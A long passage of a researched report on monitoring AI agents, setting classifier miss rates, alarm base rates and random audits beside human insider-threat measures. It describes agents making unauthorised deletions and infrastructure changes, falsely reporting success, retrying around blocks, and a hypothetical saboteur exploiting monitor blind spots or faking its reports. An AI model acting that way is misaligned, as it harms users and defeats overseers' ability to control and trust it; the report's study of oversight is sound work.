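The second, slower check reduced the false alarms from about 850 to about 40, but it also let through more of the harmful actions. It missed about nine of the 52 overeager ones.

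In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a command that would overwrite a project's shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of changes to the code, has said nothing about overwriting history. In other cases the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that one approval as covering later actions too. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

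A monitor can easily misread consent when the agent means well. An overeager agent is working on something the user asked for, so that request nearly always comes close to covering what the agent does. An adversary who sends passwords to an outside server can rarely point to such a request.

It would be easy to conclude from the table that auto mode is three times as likely to miss a well-meaning agent as a thief. But the classifier doesn't receive the agent's reasons, so it has no way to treat the same command after the same request differently because of the motive. The gap has to come from other differences between the two sets:

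- **The type of action.** The synthetic cases all involved sending data out, while the missed overeager actions included deletions and changes to infrastructure.
- **How Anthropic found them.** It generated the thefts, but took the overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. Overreach that nobody noticed is missing.
- **Tuning.** Anthropic adjusted the quick check using the same overeager actions, which may make the results on them look better than they should.
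- **Numbers.** With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

A fairer test would compare careless and deliberate versions of the same kinds of action.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on much harder cases. They wrote 128 requests for four routine tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The user's general aim was clear, but many requests were vague about the target or how far the action should reach. Authorised and unauthorised targets were similar. For example, the job to cancel might have almost the same name as one that had to keep running.

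The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 (81%) of them. Those 115 include 51 file edits that auto mode doesn't check. Auto mode's classifier reviewed the other 91 unauthorised changes and missed 64 (70%). It also blocked 32% of the authorised changes it reviewed.

The classifier had particular trouble when the stakes were higher. On shared or live systems, auto mode's miss rate was 75%, compared with 88% elsewhere, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the actions the user had allowed, compared with 9% elsewhere.

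Ji and colleagues stress that neither 81% nor 70% is comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work, whereas they chose requests at the edge of what the user had authorised. They ran each request only once, on simulated systems. One of the four jobs, clearing out stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the overall miss rate would be 64%. A language model judged which changes were authorised, and a person who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44.

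The agent still completed slightly more of the tasks safely with auto mode (32.8%) than without any checks (29.7%). The study is most useful as a warning about workplaces where vague requests and near-identical names are common.

### What the agent reports about itself

An agent's log, final report and stated confidence are useful evidence only if the agent isn't hiding anything, because a schemer could falsify all of them. A firm that was sure its agents were careless rather than scheming could use this evidence freely, though an agent can't report a mistake it doesn't know it has made.

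OpenAI has tried to make such reports more honest by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess. After the model answers, it is asked to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure of. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault never reduces the reward for the answer. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without getting the lengths right, then admitted in its confession that it had not complied.

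OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports that, in tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, in which case the model failed to confess to a larger share of its bad answers. Almost all these failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake. Barak, Wu and colleagues likewise found, in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), that models are more likely to fail to confess when they are confused than when they misbehave on purpose.

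Confessions therefore seem to work better for shortcuts a model knows it is taking than for honest mistakes. The agent that deleted a live database, thinking it was a test copy, would sincerely confess to deleting a test copy. The results also don't show that confessions would expose a capable schemer, which could lie in its confession too. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept.

Reports from models without this training are even less reliable, as the reconstructed incidents showed. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested agents on business software and found that they almost always reported success, even when the result was wrong. One agent decided, with no evidence, that damaged LED boards had to be stored in a fridge, and wrote working code on that basis. The software returned an error if the agent misspelled a field name, but not if it broke a company policy, so the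 agent had no sign that anything was wrong.

Stated confidence has similar problems. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
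| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were barely lower for failures than for successes, so a firm would struggle to use them to correct for overconfidence. Doubts during the work were no more useful. When a reviewing agent followed the task in progress, its confidence fell in 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, but it fell by about as much in tasks that went on to succeed as in those that failed. A monitor that stopped the agent whenever confidence dropped would interrupt a lot of good work.

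Asking a model for more detail about its uncertainty may not help either. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks with every method of asking, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. The average success rate across five models was also slightly lower with the most elaborate method (27.0%) than with the simplest (28.6%).

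Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates by making the reviewer suspicious of the work, telling it to look for bugs before it gave a probability. In one case, a plausible one-line fix failed after a normal reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer put the chance at 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information.

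Across the three models, normal reviewers were at least 70% confident in 72% of the failed solutions, while bug-hunting reviewers were that confident in 45%. With GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the bug-hunting reviewer was less confident in good and bad solutions alike. With the other two models, confidence fell more for the failed solutions, though the samples were too small to rule out chance.

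## How do base rates and costs set the alarm threshold?

A monitor with a lower alarm threshold stops more harmful actions, but also more harmless ones. The right threshold depends on the base rate of harmful actions and on how bad each kind of error is. Careless actions are probably far more common than sabotage, so a monitor can be good at finding mistakes even if almost none of its alarms point to sabotage.

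### How many alarms are true

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions and raised a false alarm on 0.4% of ordinary ones. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous. At those rates, auto mode would flag 830 of the dangerous actions and 3,996 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 830 of its 4,826 alarms, or 17%, would be true. (The match with the 17% miss rate is a coincidence.)

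Bayes' rule gives the share of true alarms for any base rate b, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f:

share of alarms that are true = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Here b(1 − m) is the probability that an action is dangerous and sets off an alarm, and (1 − b)f is the probability that it is harmless and sets one off. The table uses auto mode's error rates and varies only the base rate.

| Assumed base rate | Dangerous actions per million | Flagged | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
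|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 17 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | about 4,000 | 1 in 4,800 |

All four base rates are assumptions. Published rates vary widely with the setting and with what researchers count. Holistic AI (2026) reports that UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, while Anthropic found three cases of unauthorised access to live systems in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. Neither figure belongs in the table, because each run contains many actions and tests differ from ordinary work.

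If one in 1,000 actions is careless and one in a million is sabotage, a million actions produce about 830 alarms for carelessness and at most one for sabotage. A reviewer will get used to finding mistakes and may well take the saboteur's action for another mistake.

### The base-rate fallacy

A check that clears 99.6% of harmless actions can still be wrong about most of its alarms if harmful actions are rare. People tend to ignore this base rate when they judge by intuition, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works out what the fallacy means for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being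 ill.

Axelsson imagines a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is two in 100,000. Suppose the detection software caught every intrusion. If it raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be true. If it raised one per 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be true. Missing some intrusions would lower that share much less. If the software caught only 70% of them at the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be true.

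Auto mode's figures show the same pattern. At a base rate of one in 1,000, raising the miss rate from 9% to 30% would only lower the share of alarms that are true from 19% to 15%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise that share to 29%.

Test results can make alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary work, because test sets usually contain far more bad behaviour. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of rogue agents, reports that its best monitor caught 95.4% of rogue cases with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. It says 60% of that monitor's alarms were true "even at realistic base rates", but 8.1% of the test cases were rogue. If only one case in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be true. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors came from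 safe runs, and that share would also rise if unsafe runs were rarer. Figures from working security teams look worse, with The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reporting that 5.8% of AI-related security alerts were genuine risks.

### When to block an action

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma for firms when most alarms are false. Acting on every alarm is costly, but a firm that ignores them gets no benefit from the system. The firm can resolve this by comparing costs as well as probabilities.

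Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the monitor knows about it. Let L be the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the action has an expected loss of pL, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The firm should therefore block when

pL > (1 − p)C

or, after rearranging, when

p > C ÷ (C + L)

This is a standard result in decision theory. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives the same threshold for deciding whether to treat a patient. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies the comparison to agents that use tools and adds a term for what happens later in the task, since blocking an action can change what the agent does next.

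The rule changes slightly if an alarm sends the action to a person, because the firm then pays for the review whether or not the alarm is correct. If a review costs R and the reviewer always decides correctly, the review is worthwhile when p > R ÷ L. The next table uses invented prices of $1 for an automatic retry and $50 for a human review.

| Response to an alarm | Loss if the harm goes ahead | Lowest probability of harm worth acting on |
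|---|---|---|
| Automatic retry | $1,000, restored from a backup | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Automatic retry | $1 million, irreversible | about 1 in a million |
| Human review | $1,000, restored from a backup | 1 in 20 |
| Human review | $1 million, irreversible | 1 in 20,000 |

A cheap response makes it worthwhile to block on alarms that are rarely true. If an alarm is true only once in 4,800 times, blocking makes sense when the possible loss exceeds about $4,800 for a $1 retry, or $241,000 for a $50 review. If alarms are true 17% of the time, those thresholds fall to about $5 and $290.

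Auto mode relies on false alarms causing little disruption, normally just one retry. If each false alarm ended the session instead, and the alarms were independent, about 55% of sessions with 200 harmless actions would end early. Real alarms cluster, so the figure would probably be lower, but Anthropic expects that ending sessions would cause serious problems in long tasks.

Halting an agent calls for stronger evidence than blocking a single action, but requiring stronger evidence means missing more leaks. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for tool calls that leak information. With a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls, the detector caught most of the leaking calls. With a stricter threshold, suited to stopping the whole agent, it caught only 26% of the leaking episodes by the time of the first leak.

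The threshold should also fall as the possible loss rises. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls it "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust the threshold to the stakes. A firm might let an agent delete temporary files with little evidence that they are the right ones, but demand near-certainty before it deletes the only copy of a customer database. When Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode, it was stricter on shared or live systems than elsewhere, but it still missed far too much on those systems.

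The probability of harm, p, is hard to estimate, and the agent's confidence is an unreliable estimate of it. The loss is also uncertain for an action nobody has seen go wrong. But rough estimates are enough when one cost is much larger than the other. If a retry costs $1 and the loss could be $1 million, a firm should block the action whether the probability of harm is 1% or 0.01%.

### When a person has to look

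A fixed price of $50 understates the cost of human review once reviewers run out of time. In the example with 1,000 dangerous actions, reading all 4,826 alarms for five minutes each would take about 400 hours. If only one action in the million were dangerous, review would still take more than 330 hours, with an 83% chance that the dangerous action was among the alarms. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, find a similar bottleneck when regulators use AI to monitor firms. If the regulator lacks people to check what the AI flags, the false-alarm rate matters as much as how much the AI detects, and more monitoring can just lengthen the queue.

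AI review can also be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Andy Hall and Dan Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, or around $300 per transcript. These transcripts were exceptionally long, so an ordinary session would cost far less to read.

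False alarms also make reviewers less attentive. Axelsson expected operators to stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false, though he relied on research in power stations and factories because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Vivian Voss, who writes a technology blog, cites hospital figures, where 85% to 99% of alarms from patient monitors are false or need no action, and nurses stop responding to them.

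Rare targets are also harder to spot. Voss describes a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe in which trained observers missed about 7% of targets when they were common and at least 30% when they were rare. If reviewers of auto mode's alarms missed 30% of the dangerous actions, auto mode and its reviewers together would stop 58% of them, compared with 77% if the reviewers missed 7%.

A monitor partly solves this problem for careless actions by raising their share from one in 1,000 of all actions to about one in six of those a reviewer reads. If one action in a million were sabotage, it would still account for only one alarm in 4,800. The reviewer would also have to recognise the sabotage. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a monitor the company offers developers, cautions that a flag doesn't establish that an agent acted against its instructions.

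### What random checks find

A firm can also review actions at random, including those that set off no alarm. If it reviews a share r of all actions and an agent makes the same mistake n times, the probability of finding at least one instance is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If reviewers read 1% of actions, a mistake that happens 300 times has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of being caught at least once, while an act that happens once has a 1% chance. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every problem they read. If they miss 30% of them, the chances fall to 88% and 0.7%.

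Random checks suit careless agents because most of their mistakes seem to recur, and one instance is enough to reveal the cause, such as a confusing database name or an overly broad permission. But at a 1% review rate, an average of 99 instances go unreviewed before a reviewer finds one, which may be acceptable for mislabelled invoices but not for deleted databases.

Random checks on people who act deliberately work partly by deterring them. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) model an organisation that announces an audit policy to people who may lie to get benefits or credit, and penalises the lies it finds. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) find that rare random audits can also deter AI agents, but only if the penalties in training are large enough, evidence survives attempts to conceal it, and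 agents can't learn in advance which actions will be audited.

Random checks also help reviewers measure base rates instead of assuming them. If a reviewer reads n random actions and finds nothing dangerous, the true rate is below 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 10,000 actions would make a rate of one in 1,000 very unlikely, but ruling out anything above one in a million would take a clean sample of three million. Carelessness is therefore much easier to measure than sabotage, even if saboteurs don't try to look innocent.

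AI reviewers make it practical to review larger samples. Hall and Thompson had several models review agents' logs that people had already labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the cases where an agent cheated on its task and about 80% of those where it hid its abilities. Hall and Thompson conclude that such reviewers are useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not where it is vital to catch nearly every case.

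Even the estimates become unreliable when the behaviour is rare. If one run in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer that catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones will flag 5.08% of all runs. If no runs were bad, it would flag 5%. To tell these rates apart, the firm would need either a huge sample and a very precise measurement of the reviewer's false-alarm rate, or people to recheck the flagged runs.

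### Average and worst-case miss rates

An average miss rate is enough to predict losses from mistakes that arise independently of the check. An agent that confuses two databases does so because their names are similar, whatever the monitor happens to be good at spotting. Over N actions, the expected loss from the mistakes that get through is

N × b × m × L

where L is now the average loss per mistake. With a million actions, one mistake in 1,000 actions, a 17% miss rate and an average loss of $1,000, that comes to $170,000. A firm can budget for this, or work out whether a better check would pay for itself.

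The formula also assumes that the check misses expensive mistakes no more often than cheap ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 mistakes cost $9,100 each and the other 900 cost $100 each, so the average is still $1,000. If the 170 misses included all 100 expensive mistakes, the loss would be $917,000. Firms should therefore measure miss rates separately for the most damaging actions.

A saboteur could bring about this bad case on purpose. Suppose that 90% of careless mistakes are deletions, of which the check misses 10%, and the rest are changes to access rights, of which it misses 80%. Overall, the check misses 17% of careless mistakes. But an agent that knew about the weakness and could do its damage through access rights would succeed 80% of the time. It could also wait until success would do the firm the most harm. The 17% average gives no guarantee against such an agent, because the agent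 can choose different actions and moments from those that produced the average.

To estimate the average miss rate, researchers need a representative sample of real mistakes, which Anthropic tried to collect with its 52 overeager actions. They also need people or models to search for actions the check is likely to miss, which tests the worst case. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists both kinds of evaluation for the company's internal monitoring, including recorded incidents, audits of current traffic, simulated attacks and red-teaming. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet confidently measure miss rates on open-ended real traffic, so even the average is hard to establish.

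Overeager agents don't study the monitor in order to defeat it, but they may try another route when it blocks them. If the monitor independently missed 17% of attempts at a forbidden action, an agent that made three different attempts would get at least one through 43% of the time. To discourage repeated attempts, auto mode includes an instruction not to work around a block.

### Copies that repeat a mistake

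Calculations like that one assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful when many agents run on the same model. If 1,000 dangerous actions each had an independent 17% chance of getting past the check, the number of misses would nearly always be between 145 and 195. At the other extreme, all 1,000 could be the same mistake by copies of one agent, and the check could treat them all alike. There would then be a 17% chance that all 1,000 got through and an 83% chance that none did. The average is still 170 misses, but the firm has to be able to survive losing 1,000 databases at once.

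Two independent checks that each miss 17% would together miss about 3%, but two that make identical errors would still miss 17%. Anthropic's results suggest that real checks would fall between these extremes, because most of the misses it examined came from the same misreading of consent. A second check with the same weakness would add little.

A repeated mistake, such as a mistaken deletion, is easier to find, and a random check has as many chances to catch it when 300 copies of an agent each make it once as when one agent makes it 300 times. But the copies may all act within the same few minutes, before anyone has read the first log. A random check could prevent the later deletions only if the firm ran a few copies and reviewed their work before starting the rest.

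## Which countermeasures work on negligent people, and which on malicious ones?

A firm can test a few copies of an AI agent before it starts the rest. It can't do this with employees, so it trains and warns them, threatens to dismiss them, checks their work and restricts their access. Whether some of these measures work depends on the person's motive. Training can't help against an employee who already knows he is doing wrong, and the threat of dismissal does little to stop someone who hasn't noticed her mistake. Restricting access should work against both malicious and careless employees.

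The evidence for these countermeasures is very uneven. Researchers have run large randomised trials of security training, while the case for the two-person rule depends mainly on logic and accounts of crimes.

### Security training

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. For eight months in 2023, the hospital system sent them simulated phishing emails, roughly one a month. Employees in the four training groups who clicked on a link saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise. Those in the control group who clicked saw only an error message that didn't mention phishing.

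Training lowered the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The wording of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once. Employees who had just taken the hospital's required annual security course clicked about as often as those who hadn't taken it for over a year.

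More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who received one but didn't finish it. Finishing a static page of advice brought no such advantage, which suggests that the exercise taught people something and that those who finished it weren't simply more careful.

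Even the small benefit of training may have little to do with what it teaches. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company. Some of those who clicked received training, while others got only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. The warning worked as well as the training, although it didn't explain how to recognise phishing. Lain and colleagues conclude that people benefit from the reminder and that their problem is attention, not knowledge. Forcing the most susceptible employees to complete the training didn't significantly help, and neither did rewards for reporting suspicious emails.

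Other studies disagree about whether training helps. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of about 14,000 company employees, those who received training clicked more often than those who received none. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months of continuous training. But susceptibility can also fall because the emails got easier, so Ho and colleagues insist on an untrained control group.

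*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 17 campaigns and 19,341 staff at an American university to examine what happens after someone clicks. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else, partly because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the paper estimates that a click, together with the training page that followed it, raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked was sent to a training page, so the study can't show whether the training itself did harm. Training pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect.

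All these trials involve an attacker trying to fool people, so they are only indirect evidence about ordinary mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong David. But if inattention causes such mistakes, a course on email addresses would probably do no better.

### Warnings and checklists

A warning can appear just as someone is about to make a mistake, so it doesn't rely on what they remember from a course. *Phishing in Organizations* found that warnings on suspicious emails helped at the company where training backfired.

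Warnings become less effective with repetition. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tests warnings for people who use AI, cites research showing that users gradually pay less attention to repeated security warnings and follow them less often. Guards respond to alarms in the same way. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) gives the example of Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough weapons-grade uranium for thousands of bombs. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences there and set off several alarms. A new detection system had been raising ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking them. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall and assumed it was construction work.

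Checklists also work at the moment of action, by reminding people of steps they might forget. When eight hospitals around the world introduced the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, the share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. But when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists, the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The eight-hospital study compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed to its larger effect.

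A checklist also does nothing if people skip its items. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff prepared an opioid, the median participant completed one of the seven double-check items. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any of the other items.

Tools that do part of the work may be more reliable than reminders to concentrate. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a review of ways to reduce medication errors, describes two Australian studies in which electronic medication systems modestly reduced errors. Tabards that tell people not to disturb a nurse reduced interruptions but didn't consistently reduce errors.

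Warnings and checklists do little to stop malicious people. A thief looking for customer data already knows that the file contains it, and a saboteur can tick every box on a checklist and still cause harm.

### Sanctions and vetting

Deterrence theory assumes that people weigh what they would gain by breaking a rule against the punishment they would face. In its simplest form, a self-interested person obeys the rule when

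probability of getting caught × cost of the punishment > gain from breaking the rule

A thief can make this calculation, and so can an employee who knowingly emails company data home to finish a report, but someone who makes an honest mistake never does.

Reviews disagree about how well sanctions work. Some find that they reduce security policy violations overall, with a stronger effect on malicious behaviour, while others find hardly any effect. Many of the underlying studies ask employees what they have done or would do, and a dishonest employee has good reason to lie. Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) argue that researchers should directly examine the basic assumptions of deterrence theory, which may not hold in every area of information security.

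The field experiment by Lain and colleagues measured actual behavior, but it doesn't settle the question either. Their warning email was both a threat and a reminder, and it worked about as well as training that contained no explicit threat, so the reminder may account for the email's whole effect.

A malicious insider may also be able to lower his chance of getting caught. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, believed he could get away with it. Bunn and Sagan write that he searched the FBI's own database for his name to see whether he was under investigation. He also avoided moving to posts that required a lie-detector test.

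Vetting is meant to keep malicious people out. Bunn and Sagan give two reasons why it often fails. Background checks miss warning signs, and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests. Other people become dangerous only after years in the job. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years, and his employers trusted him, when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

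These cases show that vetting isn't enough, but they don't show that it is useless. Case studies leave out would-be thieves who were turned down for the job, and Bunn and Sagan still recommend screening.

Vetting does little to prevent carelessness, because loyal people make mistakes too. John Deutch passed the checks required to become director of the CIA, yet he handled highly sensitive secrets on an insecure computer connected to the internet. A search for criminal convictions or foreign contacts won't reveal who confuses similar file names, though vetting could in principle include a candidate's record of errors.

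### Double checks and the two-person rule

Hospitals have long asked a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. If both groups would have had the same error rate without the second check, the second nurse caught about 29% of the errors. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

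*Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports direct observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always double-checked when the rules required it, but only about 1% of these checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result. Such checks did no better than a single nurse working alone.

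When nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to, errors were less common and less serious. This may be because they chose to check when something seemed wrong, or because nurses who volunteer for extra checks are more careful anyway. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations from the effect of the check itself.

Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. In the classic comparison, double-checking prevented 0.86 errors per 1,000 medications, which implies about 124 hours of checking for every error prevented. This is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different hospitals. That much checking may be worthwhile for a drug that can kill at ten times the intended dose, but hardly for a mild painkiller.

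*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds it mixed. It cites an earlier review that found only three good-quality studies, one of which linked double-checking to fewer errors. Compliance in observational studies ranged from about 50% to almost 100%. Nurses skipped checks because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads or had no colleague free to help, and some deliberately skipped them when the risk seemed low.

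*Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists*, a survey at eight teaching hospitals in Ethiopia, found that anaesthetists who didn't always double-check their drugs were more likely to report having made an error. But the survey can't show whether checking prevents errors, since people who always check may be more careful in other ways.

### Why the second person repeats the mistake

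Suppose a doctor prescribes 0.5 millilitres of a drug and a nurse draws up 5. She holds up the syringe and asks a colleague, "That's half a millilitre, isn't it?" The colleague expects to see half a millilitre, so he may misread the syringe. A misleading label can fool both of them even if she says nothing.

Zhao and colleagues also describe social reasons why a second check fails. Each nurse may rely on the other to be careful, so that two people together pay less attention than one would alone. A junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior colleague. When almost every check finds nothing wrong, people start to check without thinking.

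In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription before he learns the first nurse's answer, and then they compare results. This keeps the first nurse's answer from influencing his, but it won't catch an error in the prescription unless he also considers whether the dose makes sense for the patient.

The two-person rule requires two people to be present for a dangerous or valuable operation, such as opening a vault. It can stop a thief even if the second person isn't checking the work, because he only has to be unwilling to help and able to raise the alarm. He can stop a mistake only if he notices it, so a bored colleague who watches without following the details could deter a thief and still miss a wrong dose of medication.

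Separation of duties applies the same idea to a process. One clerk adds new suppliers to the accounts and another approves payments, so neither can pay a fake supplier alone. It can also reveal honest mistakes if the second clerk checks the first clerk's entry against separate information, such as a delivery note.

Both measures fail if the two people work together. Insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. In the other 90%, an honest second person might have obstructed the crime, though some of those offenders could have recruited a partner if they had needed one. The second person may also be the offender. In one database, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites.

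Threats can also force honest people to help thieves. The vault at Northern Bank in Belfast opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004, thieves kidnapped two managers' families, forced the managers to help and took £26 million. Bunn and Sagan use such cases to argue that nuclear sites should prepare for small groups of insiders as well as individuals. These cases show how the two-person rule can fail, but they don't measure how many thefts it prevents.

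### Limits on access and damage

Least privilege, which means giving people only the access their work requires, works against both negligence and malice. A clerk who can't open patients' medical records can't sell them or email them to the wrong address. Limiting an AI agent's access works for the same reason.

The argument for restricting access is stronger than the evidence for it. The Ponemon Institute's estimate of what organisations save by restricting powerful accounts is only a correlation. Keeping access limited is also hard. In a study of IT sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, insiders had created ways into the system that their organisations didn't know about, and these would have stayed open even after an employee's official access was removed.

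Restrictions can also cause the carelessness they are supposed to contain. Staff who can't do their work without breaking a rule will often break it, for instance by borrowing a colleague's password. Bunn and Sagan cite one expert's estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless, ineffective or harmful. The figure is a guess, but they reasonably argue that senseless rules lead people to ignore sensible ones. They recommend regularly looking for senseless rules and abolishing them.

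Preparing to limit the damage also works whatever the motive. At a nuclear power station, the main steps after severe sabotage are largely the same as after a severe accident: restore electric power, keep the fuel under water and contain any radioactive release. A backup can restore a database whether someone deleted it by mistake or in revenge, provided the saboteur couldn't reach the backup. Theft is harder to undo, because stolen nuclear material or a stolen customer list could be anywhere once it has left the site.

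### Positive incentives

In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore, Perl and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute study whether organisations can reduce insider harm by treating their staff better. They focus on perceived organisational support, which is how far employees believe their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. They suggest that employees who feel supported are less likely to become resentful and turn against the organisation.

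They first examined three cases of deliberate harm by disgruntled insiders. Perceived support was low in all three, but two of the insiders got on fairly well with their colleagues and one seemed fairly absorbed in the job. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they led the researchers to focus on support in a survey.

Twenty-three organisations provided usable answers, each from one person who knew about its insider cases. The respondents used five-point scales to rate how supported employees felt and how often misconduct such as theft and sabotage occurred. Misconduct was 1.04 points lower for each one-point increase in support (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71), and 0.35 points lower for each one-point increase in fairness.

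This is weak evidence that support prevents misconduct. The same person rated both support and misconduct, so someone who liked their employer might have rated it well on both. Frequent theft could also make managers more suspicious of staff, who would then feel less supported. Moore and colleagues recruited the respondents through a network of insider-threat specialists and warn against generalising from this sample.

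They also simulated an organisation with about 1,000 employees. In the basic version, insiders caused six serious incidents in 20 years. When employees became dissatisfied at half the original rate and satisfied at 1.5 times the original rate, the number of incidents halved, and the combined yearly cost of serious incidents and everyday misconduct fell by 25%.

That saving depends mostly on assumptions about everyday misconduct. In the simulation, each satisfied employee misbehaves once every two months, dissatisfied employees do so four times as often, and each instance costs $500, which adds up to several million dollars a year. Six serious incidents at $1 million each come to only $300,000 a year. More than 90% of the simulated cost therefore comes from everyday misconduct, so we can infer little about spies and saboteurs from the 25% figure.

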